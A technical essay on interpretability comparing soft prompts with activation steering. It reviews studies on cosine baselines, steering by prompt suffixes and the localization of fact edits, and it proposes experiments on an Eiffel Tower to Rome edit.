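After the last layer, some alignment is guaranteed, because a word's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector $u$ with the activation at "of". If we ignore the final normalisation step, a prompt that shifts this activation by $\Delta h$ changes the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" by $\Delta h \cdot (u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}})$. Any prompt that reverses the answer must make this change positive, so a positive cosine after the last layer only confirms that training worked. Earlier layers are more informative, especially at "Tower", since Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts to the subject's last token.

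Some of the shift would appear with any prompt, because every prompt draws some attention away from the question. To isolate the effect of training, an experimenter can subtract the average shift caused by same-length prompts that leave the answer unchanged.

### What counts as a high cosine

The cosine between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Activations in Google's Gemma3-27B have 5,376 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014, and a cosine of 0.3 is 22 standard deviations from zero.

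Concept vectors are much less scattered than random ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of whether models notice vectors added to their activations, gives a more realistic baseline for this model. For each of 500 words, such as "bread" and "justice", the researchers recorded the layer 37 (of 62) activation at the last token of a request such as "Tell me about bread". They subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. The cosines between pairs of the resulting 500 vectors had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281.

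| Cosine | Share of squared length | Distance from the random mean | Distance from the concept mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 7 standard deviations | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 22 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 44 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 66 | 3.1 |

A cosine of 0.3 is therefore common between concept vectors. If the cosines between the 500 vectors follow a bell curve, about 17% of pairs exceed 0.3 and another 12% fall below $-0.3$. A typical vector would have a cosine above 0.3 with about 85 of the others.

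Random vectors would be this similar in a space of only about 13 dimensions, which suggests that the concept vectors share a few strong axes. The strongest, which accounts for 18.4% of their variation, runs from words such as "facts" and "knowledge" to words such as "confused" and "ambiguous". A prompt that makes the model more confident could shift activations along this axis and so appear to align with "Rome", even if the prompt had nothing to do with the city. A safer test is to compute the shift's cosine with "Rome" and with hundreds of other concepts, including many cities, and check whether "Rome" scores highest.

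Errors in estimating the direction also limit the maximum cosine. In Scherbakov and colleagues' work, two estimates of the same direction, each from eight stories per side, had a cosine of about 0.43. If their errors are independent, each estimate has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.43} \approx 0.66$ with the true direction. A shift exactly along the true direction would therefore have a cosine of only about 0.66 with such an estimate. With 128 stories per side, the cosine would be about 0.96.

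The Gemma figures cover one layer of one model, and each vector came from a single request, so other models and other ways of extracting directions need their own baselines.

### When changing one token equals adding another

The strongest theoretical link between prompts and steering is the theorem by Zhu and Zhu, in which a displacement of an existing token reproduces the effect of an extra prompt token on one attention head. The idea is that the existing token takes over both tokens' contributions. If the existing token has weight $w_t$ and value $v_t$, and the prompt token has $w_p$ and $v_p$, the displaced token needs

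$$w' = w_t + w_p, \qquad v' = \frac{w_t v_t + w_p v_p}{w_t + w_p}.$$

In the earlier single-head example, two content tokens had weights 3 and 1 and values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A prefix vector with weight 1 and value $(0, 2)$ changed the output to $(0.6, 0.6)$. Without the prefix, the second token would need a weight of 2 and a value of $(0, 1.5)$ to produce the same output, since $\big(3 \times (1, 0) + 2 \times (0, 1.5)\big)/5 = (0.6, 0.6)$.

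A suitable displacement of the token's activation $h_t$ is

$$r = \frac{w_p}{w_t + w_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z,$$

where $h_p$ is the prompt token's activation. The first term gives the right value, because the value matrix is linear. It usually gives the wrong weight, and the second term corrects this. The value matrix maps $z$ to zero, so adding $z$ leaves the value alone, but it changes the key and with it the weight. The theorem's condition is that some such $z$ affects the score with the current query. This is mild. In Llama 3 8B, a head's value matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 128, so it maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero.

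Nothing in this construction refers to a concept. The displacement depends on the prompt token, the token it replaces and the query. If a different token attends to the context, the same $r$ may no longer match.

Zhu and Zhu show that the match holds under any change in the query that is perpendicular to the keys of $h_p - h_t$ and $r$. For other changes, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries that preserve the match. Each extra prompt token can add another key direction to which the change must be perpendicular. With 128-dimensional keys, replacing a sixteen-vector prompt by displacing one token leaves at least 111 directions in which the query can vary without breaking the match, but with a 256-vector prompt there may be none.

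The theorem also assumes that the prompt doesn't change the activations of the token reading the context or of the other context tokens. Neither assumption generally holds after the first layer. With many heads, a single displacement has to work for all of them, so an exact solution may not exist. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, an openly released model, the error was very small where the theory predicts a match. It grew with distance from the safe queries and tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens.

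Zhu and Zhu then appended a written safety instruction to 100 inputs and solved for the displacement that best reproduced its effect on attention, across all heads, at the first generated token. They compared this displacement with a concept direction, the difference in means between harmless and harmful requests. The cosine between the two was positive in every layer they evaluated. They call the vectors "highly correlated" in the main text but claim only "partial directional alignment" in the appendix that describes the comparison.

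The appendix's wording is safer to rely on. A positive cosine is weak evidence when unrelated concepts often reach 0.3. The displacement is also a substitute for the prompt's effect on attention in one layer, not the induced shift, which is the change the prompt causes. And people wrote the prompt as ordinary text to express the concept of safety, whereas a trained soft prompt has no such built-in connection to a concept.

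Zhu and Zhu's practical method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary difference-of-means direction at the last token of the input, and sometimes at the next few tokens, then stops. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that comes from steering every token and did less harm to the model's accuracy. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. Brief steering can therefore have a lasting effect, as a prompt does. It is unclear whether the effect persists through the model's internal state or through the words it has already written. An answer like "Rome" may be the first token generated, in which case only the internal state could carry the effect.

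### Two routes to the same odds

The resemblance between prompting and steering is clearest in behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat both as ways to change how strongly a model believes in a concept. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior, and examples in the context add evidence. For $N$ examples and a steering strength $m$, their model of the odds is

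$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the log of the prior odds without steering, $a$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two effects, and $\alpha$ makes each new example count for less than the last. Suppose $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, 16 examples bring the odds to even, because $\sqrt{16} = 4$. With steering at strength 2, it takes 4 examples.

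They tested this on five sets of yes/no questions about personality, such as whether the model would agree with a ruthless statement. The context contained up to 128 questions already answered in character. On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the model switch to the new character, with a correlation of 0.97.

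The formula doesn't hold in every case. Steering stopped having a steady effect when it was very strong, and it had no clear effect in some models, including phi-4-mini. The examples were also ordinary text, so these results aren't direct evidence that the formula applies to trained vectors.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show whether prompts and steering vectors shift activations in the same direction, because the formula describes output probabilities. Suppose the log odds of "Rome" equal the sum of two activation coordinates. A steering vector of $(2, 0)$ adds 2 to the log odds, and a prompt that shifts the activations by $(0, 2)$ also adds 2. Their effects add up, consistent with the formula, even though the two shifts are perpendicular. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering vectors computed from several examples worked less well than vectors of the same length computed from a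 single question, which may point to a difference inside the model. They call this result counter-intuitive and don't explain it.

### Training a prompt to imitate a steering vector

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar (2026) tested whether a prompt can be trained to produce the same activations as a steering vector. The test used a direction that makes models answer English questions in German.

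The direction was the difference in mean activations between German questions with German answers and their English counterparts. Akar computed it separately for four layers. The experiment used the few formatting tokens that a chat model always receives between the user's question and its own answer:

1. Run the model on the question alone, add the German direction at the formatting tokens in the four layers, and record the resulting activations $t_{\ell,p}$ for each layer $\ell$ and position $p$.
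2. Insert a suffix $s$ of 20 positions after the question $x$, and adjust it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \big\| a_{\ell,p}(x, s) - t_{\ell,p} \big\|^2,$$

where $a_{\ell,p}(x, s)$ is the activation that the model reaches with the suffix and without steering.

3. Let the model answer with the suffix in place, and check the language with detection software.

Akar tried suffixes made of ordinary tokens, which a search replaces one at a time, and soft suffixes, which are soft prompts placed after the question. The table gives the share of 30 questions that the model answered in German. The strength is the multiple of the direction added in step 1.

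| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector itself, strength 2 | 90.0% | – |
| Ordinary tokens, strength 1 | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary tokens, strength 2 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Soft suffix, strength 1 | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Soft suffix, strength 2 | 93.3% | 70.0% |

Soft suffixes can reproduce the effect of this direction. At strength 1 they reproduced it much better than ordinary tokens did, which suggests that the vocabulary limits what a text suffix can achieve. The drop to 70.0% came from empty answers. Akar suspects that the target was too strong and pushed the activations to values from which Qwen could not produce text.

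The position of the prompt mattered too. When Akar put the ordinary tokens before the question instead of after it, the best result on Gemma-2-2B with the same kind of target was 66.7% at strength 3 and 60.0% at strength 2. Soft prompts that edit facts usually come before the question, so the suffix results may overstate what those prompts can achieve. Akar did not test soft vectors before the question.

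### From the suffix back to a vector

Akar also reversed the procedure. For each question, he recorded the activations at the formatting tokens with and without that question's suffix of ordinary tokens. The difference is the induced shift. He then removed the suffix and added the shift as a steering vector.

At strength 1, adding each question's own shift produced German in 50.0% of cases, while adding the average shift over all 30 questions produced it in 66.7%. At strength 2, the figures were 63.3% and 80.0%, compared with 90.0% for the original direction. The average was tested on the same questions used to compute it, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on new ones.

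The average probably worked better because averaging keeps the part of each shift that all the questions share and cancels much of the part specific to one question and its suffix. For example, if every shift had a cosine of 0.5 with the German direction and the remainders were unrelated to each other, the average of 30 shifts would have a cosine of 0.95. A study that reports only how well the average aligns could therefore make individual shifts look much closer to the direction than they are.

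Adding back the shift also succeeded less often than the suffix itself, which worked 86.7% of the time. This may be because a suffix stays in the context, where the answer's tokens can attend to it directly. It may also be because Akar added the shift in four layers, and the addition in an early layer carries through to the later ones, which then receive it again.

### Matching an angle and matching an activation

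Another comparison in the thesis is relevant to using the cosine as a measure. An earlier method trains a suffix so that the cosine between the activation and the steering direction reaches a chosen value. On Gemma-2-2B, with ordinary tokens, this method produced German answers 53.3% of the time when Akar applied it to the same formatting tokens, and 40.0% of the time when he applied it to a single token, as the original method does. Matching the full activation produced them 86.7% of the time.

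A cosine fixes only the angle between the activation and the direction, not the activation's length or the part of it that doesn't lie along the direction. That may explain the gap, although one objective could also be easier to optimise than the other. This method also computes the cosine using the whole activation rather than the shift. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the intended angle as proof of the intended effect.

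Even the distance to the full target did not determine how well a suffix worked. Akar trained one suffix on 20 questions and tested it on 30 new ones, where 73.3% of Gemma's answers were in German. In a second run, he had GPT-5.5 rewrite the suffix as fluent text halfway through and then continued the search. This raised the share of German answers to 96.7%, though the final distance to the target hardly differed. For the other concept in the thesis, a suffix could also match the target activations closely and still fail to produce the behaviour.

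The experiments used small models and mostly a single random seed. The soft suffix scored 93.3% and the steering vector 90.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. The difference between 53.3% and 86.7% is ten questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### A prompt trained only on text

Akar trained soft suffixes to target a direction, but soft prompts normally learn from examples of the wanted output. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what a prompt trained this way does inside a model.

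The researchers started with a 20-billion-parameter model and an expert version of it trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They put a soft prompt of 256 vectors before the original model's input and trained the prompt on the expert's correct solutions. They then ran both models on the same solutions and compared their next-token predictions. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert was 0.225 without the prompt and 0.030 with it, so the prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the models. Before training, the prompt closed 2% of the gap.

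The trained prompt made the model more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". It seems to make the model check its intermediate results, as the expert does. A written instruction to check each result before moving on closed only 2.1% of the gap.

This sounds like it could be a concept direction, perhaps one for "checking" as opposed to "concluding". Zhang and colleagues did not estimate such a direction, but they traced how the prompt's influence travels by blocking attention to the prompt from some tokens and measuring how much of its benefit remained.

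| Tokens that could attend to the prompt | Benefit that remained |
|---|---|
| Only the tokens of the solution | 80% |
| Only the tokens of the input, including the question | 33% |
| None | about 1% |

Most of the effect comes from the solution's words attending to the prompt as the model writes them. The percentages for the two routes add up to more than 100, so the routes overlap.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues let only the solution's tokens attend to the prompt. In layer 5, they replaced what each of these tokens received from the prompt with the average across all of these tokens. The remaining benefit fell from 80% to 28%.

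This counts against the simplest form of the steering account. A steering vector is added identically to every token, so if the prompt worked that way, replacing each token's contribution with the average should have made little difference. But the test doesn't rule out a single direction whose strength varies between tokens. In the one-head formula, a prompt vector adds a fixed value in proportion to the attention it receives from each token. Averaging removes this variation in strength as well as any variation in direction. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the size of each token's contribution and replacing only its direction.

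Longer prompts recovered more of the expert's gain in accuracy. In a separate series of training runs, 2 vectors recovered 51% of the gain, 8 vectors 74%, 32 vectors 90% and 256 vectors 93%. This could mean that the prompt needs several directions, or that it needs only one but is easier to train with more vectors.

These analyses concern one prompt for one task, and Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals. A mathematics solution can also run to thousands of tokens, which gives the prompt far more chances to affect the text than a factual edit does. In a factual edit, the model predicts "Rome" at "of", the last word of the question, so the prompt has to affect the activations at "of" directly or through earlier words such as "Tower". The same masking experiment could show which route an edit takes.

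### Reaching a direction and tending towards it

The phrase "soft prompts follow concept directions" can mean two things. One is reachability, which means that some prompt produces a shift along the direction. The other is tendency, which means that a prompt trained only on answers ends up producing such a shift. In symbols, a direction $v$ is reachable if

$$\min_P \big\| h([P; X]) - (h(X) + \alpha v) \big\|^2$$

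is small for a useful strength $\alpha$. Tendency concerns the prompt $P^*$ that comes out of training on the answer loss, and requires $\cos(\Delta h(P^*), v)$ to be high compared with the baseline for other concepts.

Akar's results are good evidence that prompts can reach one broad direction in two small models. They are not evidence that prompts tend towards that direction in ordinary training, because the loss contained the target activations. Being able to reach a direction is necessary for ordinary training to lead a prompt there, but it is not sufficient.

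A short calculation shows why the two can come apart. Let $h$ hold the activations of all positions in one layer, $g$ the gradient of the answer loss with respect to $h$, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the prompt. One small step of gradient descent changes the prompt by $-\eta J^\top g$. To first order, the activations therefore change by

$$\delta h = -\eta\, J J^\top g.$$

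The step lowers the loss, but it favours changes that the prompt can make easily. Suppose the answer depends equally on two coordinates, and only the second represents where the landmark is. If a prompt change of a given size can move the first coordinate three times as far as the second, the step goes along $(9, 1)$. Its cosine with the location direction $(0, 1)$ is only 0.11, even though steering along $(0, 1)$ would also change the answer.

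There are also reasons to expect some tendency to follow concept directions. If later layers use the location direction to choose an answer, $g$ will have a component along it. Training on many facts should also favor a shift along a direction they all share over a shortcut that may work for only one sentence. A prompt like MEMENTO's, which restored old answers across many edits, should therefore be more likely to follow a general direction than a prompt trained on the Eiffel Tower alone. This is a conjecture that needs a direct test.

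None of the studies described here reports such a test for an edited fact. The table shows what each one lacks.

| Study | Prompt | What the prompt was fitted to | Compared with a concept direction | Edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Zhu | Written instruction | Nothing | Yes, through a substitute for the shift | No |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Written examples | Nothing | Only in effect on behaviour | No |
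| Akar | Ordinary tokens and soft vectors | Steered activations | Yes, as the training target | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Soft vectors | Correct solutions | No | No |
| Baser and colleagues | Soft vectors | Old answers and the original model's predictions | No | Yes |

Akar came close to testing whether suffixes trained only on output tend to follow the German direction. For comparison, he also trained suffixes of ordinary tokens solely to make the model begin with the German for "Here is my answer in German:". These produced German answers in 36.7% of cases on Gemma-2-2B and 83.3% on Qwen3-1.7B. He compared only success rates. Measuring the activation shifts from these suffixes against the German direction would show whether training on output produces the same shifts as training on activations.

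A test for facts could use edits that make a model place Paris landmarks in Rome. The experimenter would estimate the direction from "in Paris" to "in Rome" using statements about other landmarks, with enough statements that two independent estimates agree closely. They would then train several soft prompts from different random starts, only on answers, and measure the activation shifts at the tokens "Tower" and "of" in every layer. Control prompts that keep the answer as "Paris" would show how much of each shift comes from having any prompt, and directions for hundreds of other city pairs would serve as the baseline.

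The test would also need a prompt trained to match the direction itself, as in Akar's experiment. If that prompt reached a high cosine while the answer-trained prompts scored no higher for Rome than for unrelated cities, then prompts can shift activations along the direction, but ordinary training does not tend to produce that shift. If the matching prompt also had a low cosine, low cosines for the others would be little evidence about ordinary training, because the search could not find a closer match even when trained to do so.

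## What alignment would and would not show about the mechanism

Suppose the test on Paris landmarks came out positive, and prompts trained only on answers shifted activations along the direction from "in Paris" to "in Rome". It would be natural to conclude that these prompts change the answer by way of the model's own concept of where a landmark stands. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Adding the direction $v$ to the activations makes the model treat a Paris landmark as standing in Rome.
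2. The prompt's shift has a larger component along $v$ than along comparable directions.
3. That component is what changes the answer.

A cosine measures only the prompt's component along $v$. It does not show whether $v$ has the right effect, or whether the prompt's effect comes from that component. An experimenter has to intervene in the model to answer these causal questions, and the results of such interventions are easy to misread.

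### Four directions for one fact

Because "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is a statement rather than a single concept, several directions could correspond to it. The last column of the table gives the effect each direction should have if it represents what it is named for.

| Direction | Estimated from | Expected effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Texts about Rome and texts about other subjects | Roman things come up more often, whatever the question |
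| Relation | Questions about location and questions about height or age | The model answers with a place, but no particular one |
| Answer | The same landmarks described as being in Rome and in Paris | The model puts landmarks in Rome |
| Truth | True and false statements | The model accepts "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" when asked to judge it |

The answer direction is the best candidate for $v$, but adding it to a question about the Louvre should shift the model's answer there too. An edit is specific to the tower because the shift is large at "Tower" and small at "Louvre". In ROME, this selectivity comes from the matrix, which responds to the tower's key. A soft prompt would have to produce it through attention, and measuring the cosine only on the tower question cannot show whether it does.

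### Steering through an idle route

An experimenter could try to avoid this problem by fitting a direction to the one fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) did this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT2-XL on "The Colosseum is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in", then used gradient descent to search an MLP's hidden activations for a single direction along which copying from the first run into the second would produce "Rome".

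Makelov and colleagues found directions that worked, but two checks suggested that the model did not normally use them. The effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Copying the whole hidden activation, which should have been at least as effective, had almost no effect.

Their toy network shows how this can happen. It takes a number $x$, sets three hidden units to $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit tracks the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so only the third passes $x$ to the output. Suppose we copy the hidden units' component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The direction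 seems to carry the input, but the copied difference came from the first unit, which cannot affect the output, and changed the output through the second, which is normally 0.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check can also reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, the genuine direction is the third unit, $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the part that the output weights cancel out leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and copying along that gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also object to fitting a direction to one pair of facts, because it then only has to reproduce the other run's answer. They argue that a direction should be fitted to many examples and then work on separate ones.

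Both objections are fair, but the worry remains. In another task, where GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on separate examples. They still found an effective direction in an MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers. A layer with random weights cannot have learned a concept, so successful steering there is not evidence of what the model learned.

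They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because everything a layer adds at a position has to pass through it. In the names task, removing the part of a residual stream direction that the relevant later heads ignore reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, on a scale where 100% eliminates the model's average preference for the right name. The effect of the MLP direction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

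A difference of means is less exposed to this problem than a fitted direction, because a unit that is always 0 contributes nothing to it. In the toy network, it points along $(1, 0, 1)$. A learned prompt is more exposed, because gradient descent will use an idle route if that lowers the loss. Suppose a prompt shifted the hidden units by $(2, 2, 0)$, as the copying did. This shift has a cosine of 0.5 with $(1, 0, 1)$, but its component along that direction raises the output by only 1, a quarter of the total effect. The remainder, $(1, 2, -1)$, raises it by 3.

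### Where an edit works and where the model holds the fact

A related difficulty has already come up in weight editing. Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer by tracing where a model recalls facts, which suggests that an edit should work best where tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers and used ROME to edit it in nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

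The average edit score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and above 96% at every other layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between an edit's score and the strength of the tracing result was $-0.13$, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The scores are so close to the maximum that they leave little variation for tracing to predict, which may explain some of this. But Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. Tracing helped somewhat in a variant where the edit has to restore the correct answer after noise is added to the subject, which closely matches the tracing procedure, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

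They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact in normal use, whereas editing shows which weights can override it. Makelov and colleagues propose a mechanism for this difference. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, a ROME edit is close to an intervention along one direction of the MLP's hidden activations. Removing the part of that direction that the output matrix maps to zero lowers the score to below 0.001. ROME can therefore work by activating a normally inactive pathway in a layer that doesn't hold the fact.

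In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that the choice of control can determine the result. They picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best predicted whether an answer was truthful. Adding difference-of-means vectors at those heads made the model more truthful, while adding them at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

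When the added vectors were trained instead of computed from averages, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training the attention output matrices in all layers. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five each matched that result on their own, though none of the five had predicted truthfulness well. The chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores.

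This is one behaviour in one fairly old model, but it is directly relevant to soft prompts because they are also trained. If an experimenter compares a trained prompt with untrained random vectors, the prompt will probably look special whatever it does. A fair comparison needs a control that was given the same opportunity for optimisation. The results on ROME also show that the layer where $v$ steers best need not be the layer where the prompt acts, so the experimenter has to look at every layer.

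### Alignment that comes from the answer

Any method that changes the model's answer also produces alignment after the last layer, whether it is a soft prompt, a written instruction, a ROME edit or a LoRA adapter. Late in the network, the activation changes from all four will therefore resemble a direction estimated from statements about Rome, even if the methods have nothing else in common.

For example, let the first of three coordinates stand for the output "Rome", the second for the landmark's location and the third for something unrelated. A late-layer estimate of $v$ might be $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, and a prompt's shift might be $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. Their cosine is 0.64, although the shift's location coordinate is 0. If the output coordinate is removed from both vectors, their cosine is 0.

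The problem starts before the last layer, because a model's answer forms over several layers. The logit lens shows roughly where this happens. In layers where the lens already ranks "Rome" as the most likely word, alignment shows little beyond the fact that the edit worked.

This problem hardly arises at "Tower", because the next word is "is" and the model is unlikely to be preparing "Rome" as its output there. A shift towards Rome at "Tower" in a middle layer can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries it to "of".

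A prompt can also align with the direction from the old answer to the new one just by suppressing the old answer. Suppose each city has its own coordinate, with Paris first and Rome second, so the direction from Paris to Rome is $(-1, 1, 0)$. A prompt that only suppresses "Paris" shifts activations by $(-1, 0, 0)$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with that direction. The shift has the same cosine with the direction from Paris to Madrid or any other city. If the cosine for Rome isn't clearly higher than the baseline for other cities, the prompt is mostly suppressing Paris.

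### A cosine of 0.7 with little effect

Even if a shift passes these checks, its effect may come from something other than its component along $v$. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives an example. It studies why models cave, which means abandoning a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, as in "I think the answer is B".

They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned to act as an assistant, which gives in to wrong hints more often in chat format. They averaged each model's activations at the position where the answer begins, using multiple-choice questions without hints, and took the difference between the two averages. They added this difference vector to the base model in layer 12 or 14 and measured how often it chose the hinted wrong option. They did the same with three other vectors.

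| Vector added to the base model | Cosine with the fine-tuning vector (layer 12 / 14) | Share of answers that followed the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning vector | 1 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Shift caused by eight dialogue turns in the prompt | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.62 |
| Shift caused by fine-tuning on prompts that are not multiple-choice | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Random vector of about the same length | Near 0 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
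| None | – | 0.18 |

Two vectors each had a cosine of about 0.7 with the effective vector, but one produced much of the effect and the other produced little. In layer 12, the vector with the stronger effect had the lower cosine. Gupta and colleagues conclude that cosine alone does little to predict a vector's effect.

The test used only 120 items and one random vector, and 45 of the items shared their question with an item used to compute the vectors. The difference between 0.28 and 0.18 is about 12 items. The fine-tuning vector also did some damage, since the base model with the vector answered only 40% of these questions correctly without a hint, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model. The ineffective shift may have been shorter, which cosine similarity doesn't measure, or the part of it perpendicular to the fine-tuning vector may have cancelled the effect of the rest. Adding only the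 shift's component along the fine-tuning vector would help separate these explanations.

The eight dialogue turns are an ordinary text prompt, so the table also compares a prompt's shift with one caused by weight training. The two shifts overlap substantially, but there is no baseline of unrelated concepts to judge 0.64 or 0.72 against. Patching gives better evidence about the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues reset the outputs of six attention heads to their values without the hint, which undid 53% of the caving that appeared with the dialogue turns. Resetting random sets of six heads undid at most 7%. Patching results are harder to misread than the effects of adding a trained vector, because the model itself produced the reset values and nobody fitted them to bring about the result.

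Comparing questions where the edit works with those where it fails would also help. If the component along $v$ produces the new answer, it should be larger when the edit works. MEMENTO's prompts failed a similar check, because they weakened the edit's contribution about equally whether or not the old answer came back.

### What a low cosine would leave open

A negative result would also be hard to interpret. A prompt might use the same mechanism as $v$ and still have a low cosine with it, for at least three reasons.

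Later layers are nonlinear and can merge different shifts. Suppose an MLP unit in layer 12 responds to the sum of two coordinates. If a steering vector raises the first coordinate in layer 11 and a prompt raises the second, the two shifts are perpendicular in that layer but have the same effect through the unit. Something similar happened in Stable Diffusion's text encoder with the "strawberry" vector that came out as a sombrero. A low cosine in one layer is therefore weaker evidence of a different mechanism than a low cosine in every layer up to where the answer forms.

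The effect may also be spread over many tokens. Suppose steering adds 8 units along $v$ at "Tower", while a prompt shifts each of the sentence's eight tokens by 1 unit along $v$ and 5 units orthogonal to it. The cosine between the prompt's shift and $v$ is then only $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.2$ at each token, but if later attention sums the components along $v$, the total is 8, the same as with steering. The prompt could also bypass "Tower", because "of" can attend to the soft vectors directly.

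The direction of a sixteen-vector prompt's shift can vary with the query. A selective edit should produce a component that appears only when the question is about the tower, and averaging the shift over many questions could hide it. The experimenter therefore has to compute the cosine for each question separately.

The direction $v$ may also be just one of several with the same effect, as with the steering vectors computed under different prompt formats.

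If every negative result could be explained away, the claim of a shared mechanism would be untestable. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore say in advance where the two routes converge, for instance in the same later heads or in similar activations at "of" a few layers later, so that patching can test the prediction.

### An experiment on the Eiffel Tower

Akar's suffixes showed that a prompt can reach a chosen direction. To find out whether an ordinary prompt edit works through one, an experimenter could add interventions to the test on Paris landmarks, using an open model such as Llama 3 8B:

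1. Estimate $v$ without using the Eiffel Tower. Write short passages about invented landmarks, each in two versions that differ only in the city, so that everything about the landmark itself cancels. Scherbakov and colleagues build their stories in a similar way, writing one setup and then both versions from it.
2. Check that $v$ steers real landmarks that played no part in the estimate. Scherbakov and colleagues multiply a unit vector by the average length of activations in the layer and by a factor between 0.1 and 0.5, which makes strengths comparable across layers. A good $v$ should change a landmark's country and local language as well as its city.
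3. Train ten soft prompts from different random starts to move the tower to Rome, with a locality term and no mention of $v$ in the loss. Keep the prompts that fail, for comparison.
4. Measure each prompt's shift at "Tower" and "of" in every layer before "Rome" leads under the logit lens. Compare its component along $v$ with its components along the directions from Paris to 199 other cities. If no city were special, Rome would come first by luck once in 200 times.
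5. Remove the component along $v$ and see whether "Paris" returns. Then keep only that component and see whether "Rome" appears.

For the last step, record the activations $h^{P}$ with the prompt and $h^{0}$ without it, and let $\hat v$ be $v$ scaled to length 1. The removal test runs the model with the prompt and replaces each activation $h$ by

$$h - \big((h - h^{0}) \cdot \hat v\big)\,\hat v,$$

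which resets the coordinate along $v$ to its value without the prompt. The retention test runs the model without the prompt and replaces $h$ by

$$h + \big((h^{P} - h) \cdot \hat v\big)\,\hat v,$$

which gives that coordinate its prompted value and leaves the rest alone. In the toy network, with a shift of $(2, 2, 0)$ and $v$ along $(1, 0, 1)$, the output is 1 without the prompt and 5 with it. Removal gives 4 and retention gives 2. Both tests assign the component a quarter of the effect. In a real model the two shares can differ, and a large gap between them would mean that the component interacts with the rest of the shift.

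The component has to be removed at several layers, because the words of the question keep attending to the prompt and can pick the component up again. But removal should stop before the layer where "Rome" becomes the top prediction under the logit lens, because removing the answer's direction near the last layer would bring back "Paris" however the prompt worked.

The experimenter should record both how often the answer changes and how much the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" changes. Wu and colleagues point out that an intervention can halve a model's preference for one of two options without changing its answer, as when that option's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

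Each comparison rules out a different explanation:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A text prompt that puts the tower in Rome | Whether words take the same route as learned vectors |
| A ROME edit with the same new answer | Whether a weight edit takes that route too |
| Soft prompts trained on the same questions with the answers shuffled | Whether training on these questions and city names is enough to cause alignment |
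| Random directions of equal length | Whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| Soft prompts trained with a penalty on their component along $v$ | Whether a prompt can make the edit without $v$ |

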